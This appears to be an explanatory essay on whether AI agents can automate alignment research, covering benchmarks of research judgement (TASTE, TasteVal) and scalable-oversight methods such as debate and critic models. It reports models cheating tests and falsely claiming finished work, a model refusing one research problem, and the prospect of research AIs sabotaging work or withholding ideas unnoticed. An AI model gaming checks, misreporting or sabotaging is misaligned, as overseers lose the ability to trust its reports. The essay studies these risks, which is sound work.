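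Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, and usually correct them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may learn of the mistake from the damage the system does after its release.

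Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in automated research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file named scheming_test.py, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also write so much that reviewers may have to hurry.

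Even if every study is sound, people can go wrong in adding the studies up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Agents run ten experiments, each of which would expose a scheming model half of the time and never accuses an innocent one, and all ten find nothing. If the experiments are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption about how scheming models behave, in which case none of them could have found anything. The chance of scheming is then

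$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2}{1 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2} \approx 17\%,$$

and a thousand more experiments of the same kind would hardly lower it. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share a false assumption, much as repeated votes from one model tend to share errors.

Nobody has measured how common such errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But testers caught those cases, and the argument is about errors that nobody catches. In one of the experiments Bowkis and colleagues propose, one team would use agents to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use agents to look for them.

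The ten repairs partly support their worry about indirect measures. The deception repair, for example, looked much better on its benchmarks than in the audits. Carlsmith could fairly reply that further experiments exposed the weakness, as they would in normal science. That reply gets weaker as models improve, because evaluators may not have a second measure they can trust when a system is much more capable than they are.

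### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly measures one kind of judgement, the ability to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

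The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The labels and scores agreed 77% of the time, rising to 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals.

With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points. If 19 models guessed independently at random, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's total is poor evidence that it can judge proposals at all. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which is harder to attribute to luck. That implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, clearly worse than guessing. On such pairs, models tend to favour the proposal that answers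 the question better, although they are instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points across models.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to help much with this one. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports a rerun with three newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Whatever made models much better at mathematics and programming during 2026 apparently did little to improve them at this task.

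The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs for which somebody had a strong, clear preference. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. About 28% of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or doubt about how well a proposal answered its question, which more careful reading and writing might fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views about what matters, so ten other researchers might well have preferred different proposals. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

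### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a model's judgement by results instead of opinions. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate Coder agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so that the Researcher's programming ability doesn't affect the comparison. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one GPU or 120 hours have passed.

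Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each problem, worked with the same Coder and the same budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline and compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it could typically match 40 hours of the expert's experiments in about 17. Its average cost per run was about a thirtieth of an expert's.

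The 95% interval for that multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems. The comparison mostly favored the experts, because it set the models' average run against the best human attempt. But the experts couldn't use AI to help design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. Models are therefore improving quickly at matching an expert's result with less computing, but more slowly at surpassing it.

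### Why the two results differ

Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE because the two tests require different kinds of judgement. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and a Researcher with a bad idea finds out from the next experiment and can try another. In TASTE, a model gets one chance to say which problem and approach deserve months of work, with no results to learn from. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems as part of research taste but deliberately left it out of TasteVal, and they acknowledge designing their tasks to be easy to check. Developers can also train models far more easily on such tasks, using the score as the reward, than on choices between proposals.

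The models also used far fewer tokens on TASTE, at most a few thousand per judgement, whereas a Researcher in TasteVal could work for up to five days with no token limit. Longer reasoning might help on TASTE as well. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned at length, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

TASTE's answer key could also be wrong. Unlike TasteVal's, which is based on experimental results, it relies on researchers' judgement, and a model that disagrees with those researchers might have better judgement than they do. Researchers could check this by carrying out both proposals in a sample of pairs, though someone would still have to judge which results were more valuable.

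Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a similar contrast in biology. In a test, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Yet in a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details.

### Whether a scaffold can supply insight

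An old objection to automated research is that a scaffold can't supply insight a model lacks. On this view, the hard parts of research are thinking of a hypothesis worth testing and interpreting the results. A scaffold can fetch relevant papers or run more attempts, but neither helps if the model would never have the necessary idea.

The coverage formula supports part of this. If the chance of producing the right idea is zero on each attempt, more attempts don't help. But if the chance is one in a thousand, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing it. A scaffold can therefore reliably produce a rare insight, provided it has a checker that can find the few good attempts among thousands of bad ones.

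Models have also shown more insight than many people who raised this objection expected. In 2026, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, showing that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. That autumn, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of problems (Mowshowitz, *AI #190*). In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz first mentions the Lean proof in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which attributes it to Claude and leaves discussion to a later post. This insight is uneven, though. A few weeks after the Jacobian result, the newsletter post *Fable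 Falls On Its Face* described the same model failing a question that a rival answered correctly.

The mathematical results show that language models can have important new ideas, but they don't show that scaffolds supplied those ideas. TasteVal suggests that the model contributes most of the judgement. Most of the models it tested ran in a ReAct loop with the same Coder, and the newer ones did much better.

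Mathematicians can also check a proof exactly, so a model can propose any number of wrong ones at little risk. If a model had an equally good idea about how scheming might arise in training, nobody could confirm it that way. The model would have to persuade people, and a model with a bad idea might be just as persuasive. The objection is therefore stronger against a scaffold's ability to tell which ideas are right than against a model's ability to come up with them.

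### Helping a weaker judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate well alone. Several are scaffolds in which models break the work into parts, argue about it or criticise it before a person judges it.

Decomposition splits the evaluation into questions that are each easier to answer. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. A large crowd of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even with the job divided into many small parts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still need expert judgement. For example, a judge checking a safety case might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the system awaiting release, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole case. Existing methods also mostly assume that combining the answers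 is straightforward, but the answers are probabilities that may depend on one another, as in the example of the ten experiments. Decomposition can still be useful if each question is easier to judge than the original.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a capable opponent will expose a false argument the judge would have missed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. Part of this gain must come from debaters passing on what was in the stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that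 debate helped weaker judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Evaluating a threat model is more like those other tasks, since the reviewer can usually read everything relevant and the hard part is knowing what to conclude.

A critic model looks for flaws in one piece of work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained one to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. A programmer can often settle whether a bug is real by running the code. But if a critic reports that a safety case rests on a bad assumption, somebody also has to judge whether the criticism is right.

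TASTE includes a small test of how discussion between researchers affects their judgements on these harder questions. Baig and colleagues found that, overall, the researchers agreed with colleagues outside their own discussion 53% of the time before it and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements they held with strong confidence, and fell among the rest. The 59% and 68% figures rest on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. If it is real, discussion did more to show the researchers which of their judgements to trust than to improve those judgements. That would still be valuable in a scaffold, which could send the doubtful cases to more people.

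Baig and colleagues did not give the models a discussion stage, which a LessWrong reader suggested trying. Discussion might help copies of one model less than it helps people, because the copies tend to have the same blind spots. All these methods also become less reliable if the AIs doing the research deliberately sabotage their work or withhold their best ideas, which would be easiest to do unnoticed when research is judged rather than scored.

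### Keeping pace with capability research

Developers hope that automated researchers will help alignment keep up with increasingly capable models, but the same agents can make models more capable. A capability researcher can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Most of the problems that Jaffe and Sherburn describe can be worked on this way. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 in late 2026, and possibly by as much as 3.

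The need for human judgement limits how much agents can speed up alignment research. Suppose that half of alignment research needs such judgement and continues at its old speed, while agents do the other half ten times as fast. The research as a whole then takes 55% as long, making it 1.8 times as fast. If only a tenth of capability research needs human judgement, the same agents make it 5.3 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why better agents could widen the gap between the two fields even if they did every scored task equally well in both.

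Some considerations favour alignment research. Capability research also requires judgement, for example about which results from small models will hold in large ones, and its agents cheat on scored tasks too. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on these problems for commercial reasons, and alignment researchers could use the solutions. Many alignment experiments need little computing power. Each trial by Chen and colleagues' agents needed only one GPU, while a change to a developer's main training process may need a far larger test. This advantage would shrink if misalignment turned out to arise in the original training, because alignment researchers would then have to experiment with that training too.

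The balance also depends on how developers divide their resources. OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised. Carlsmith writes that even after someone had built an alignment MVP, automation could fail for lack of computing power, money, staff or time. Because time may run short, he considers restraint in capability research extremely important whether or not automation succeeds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for pacing frontier AI development, most recently in an essay on AI legislation that Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #197*.
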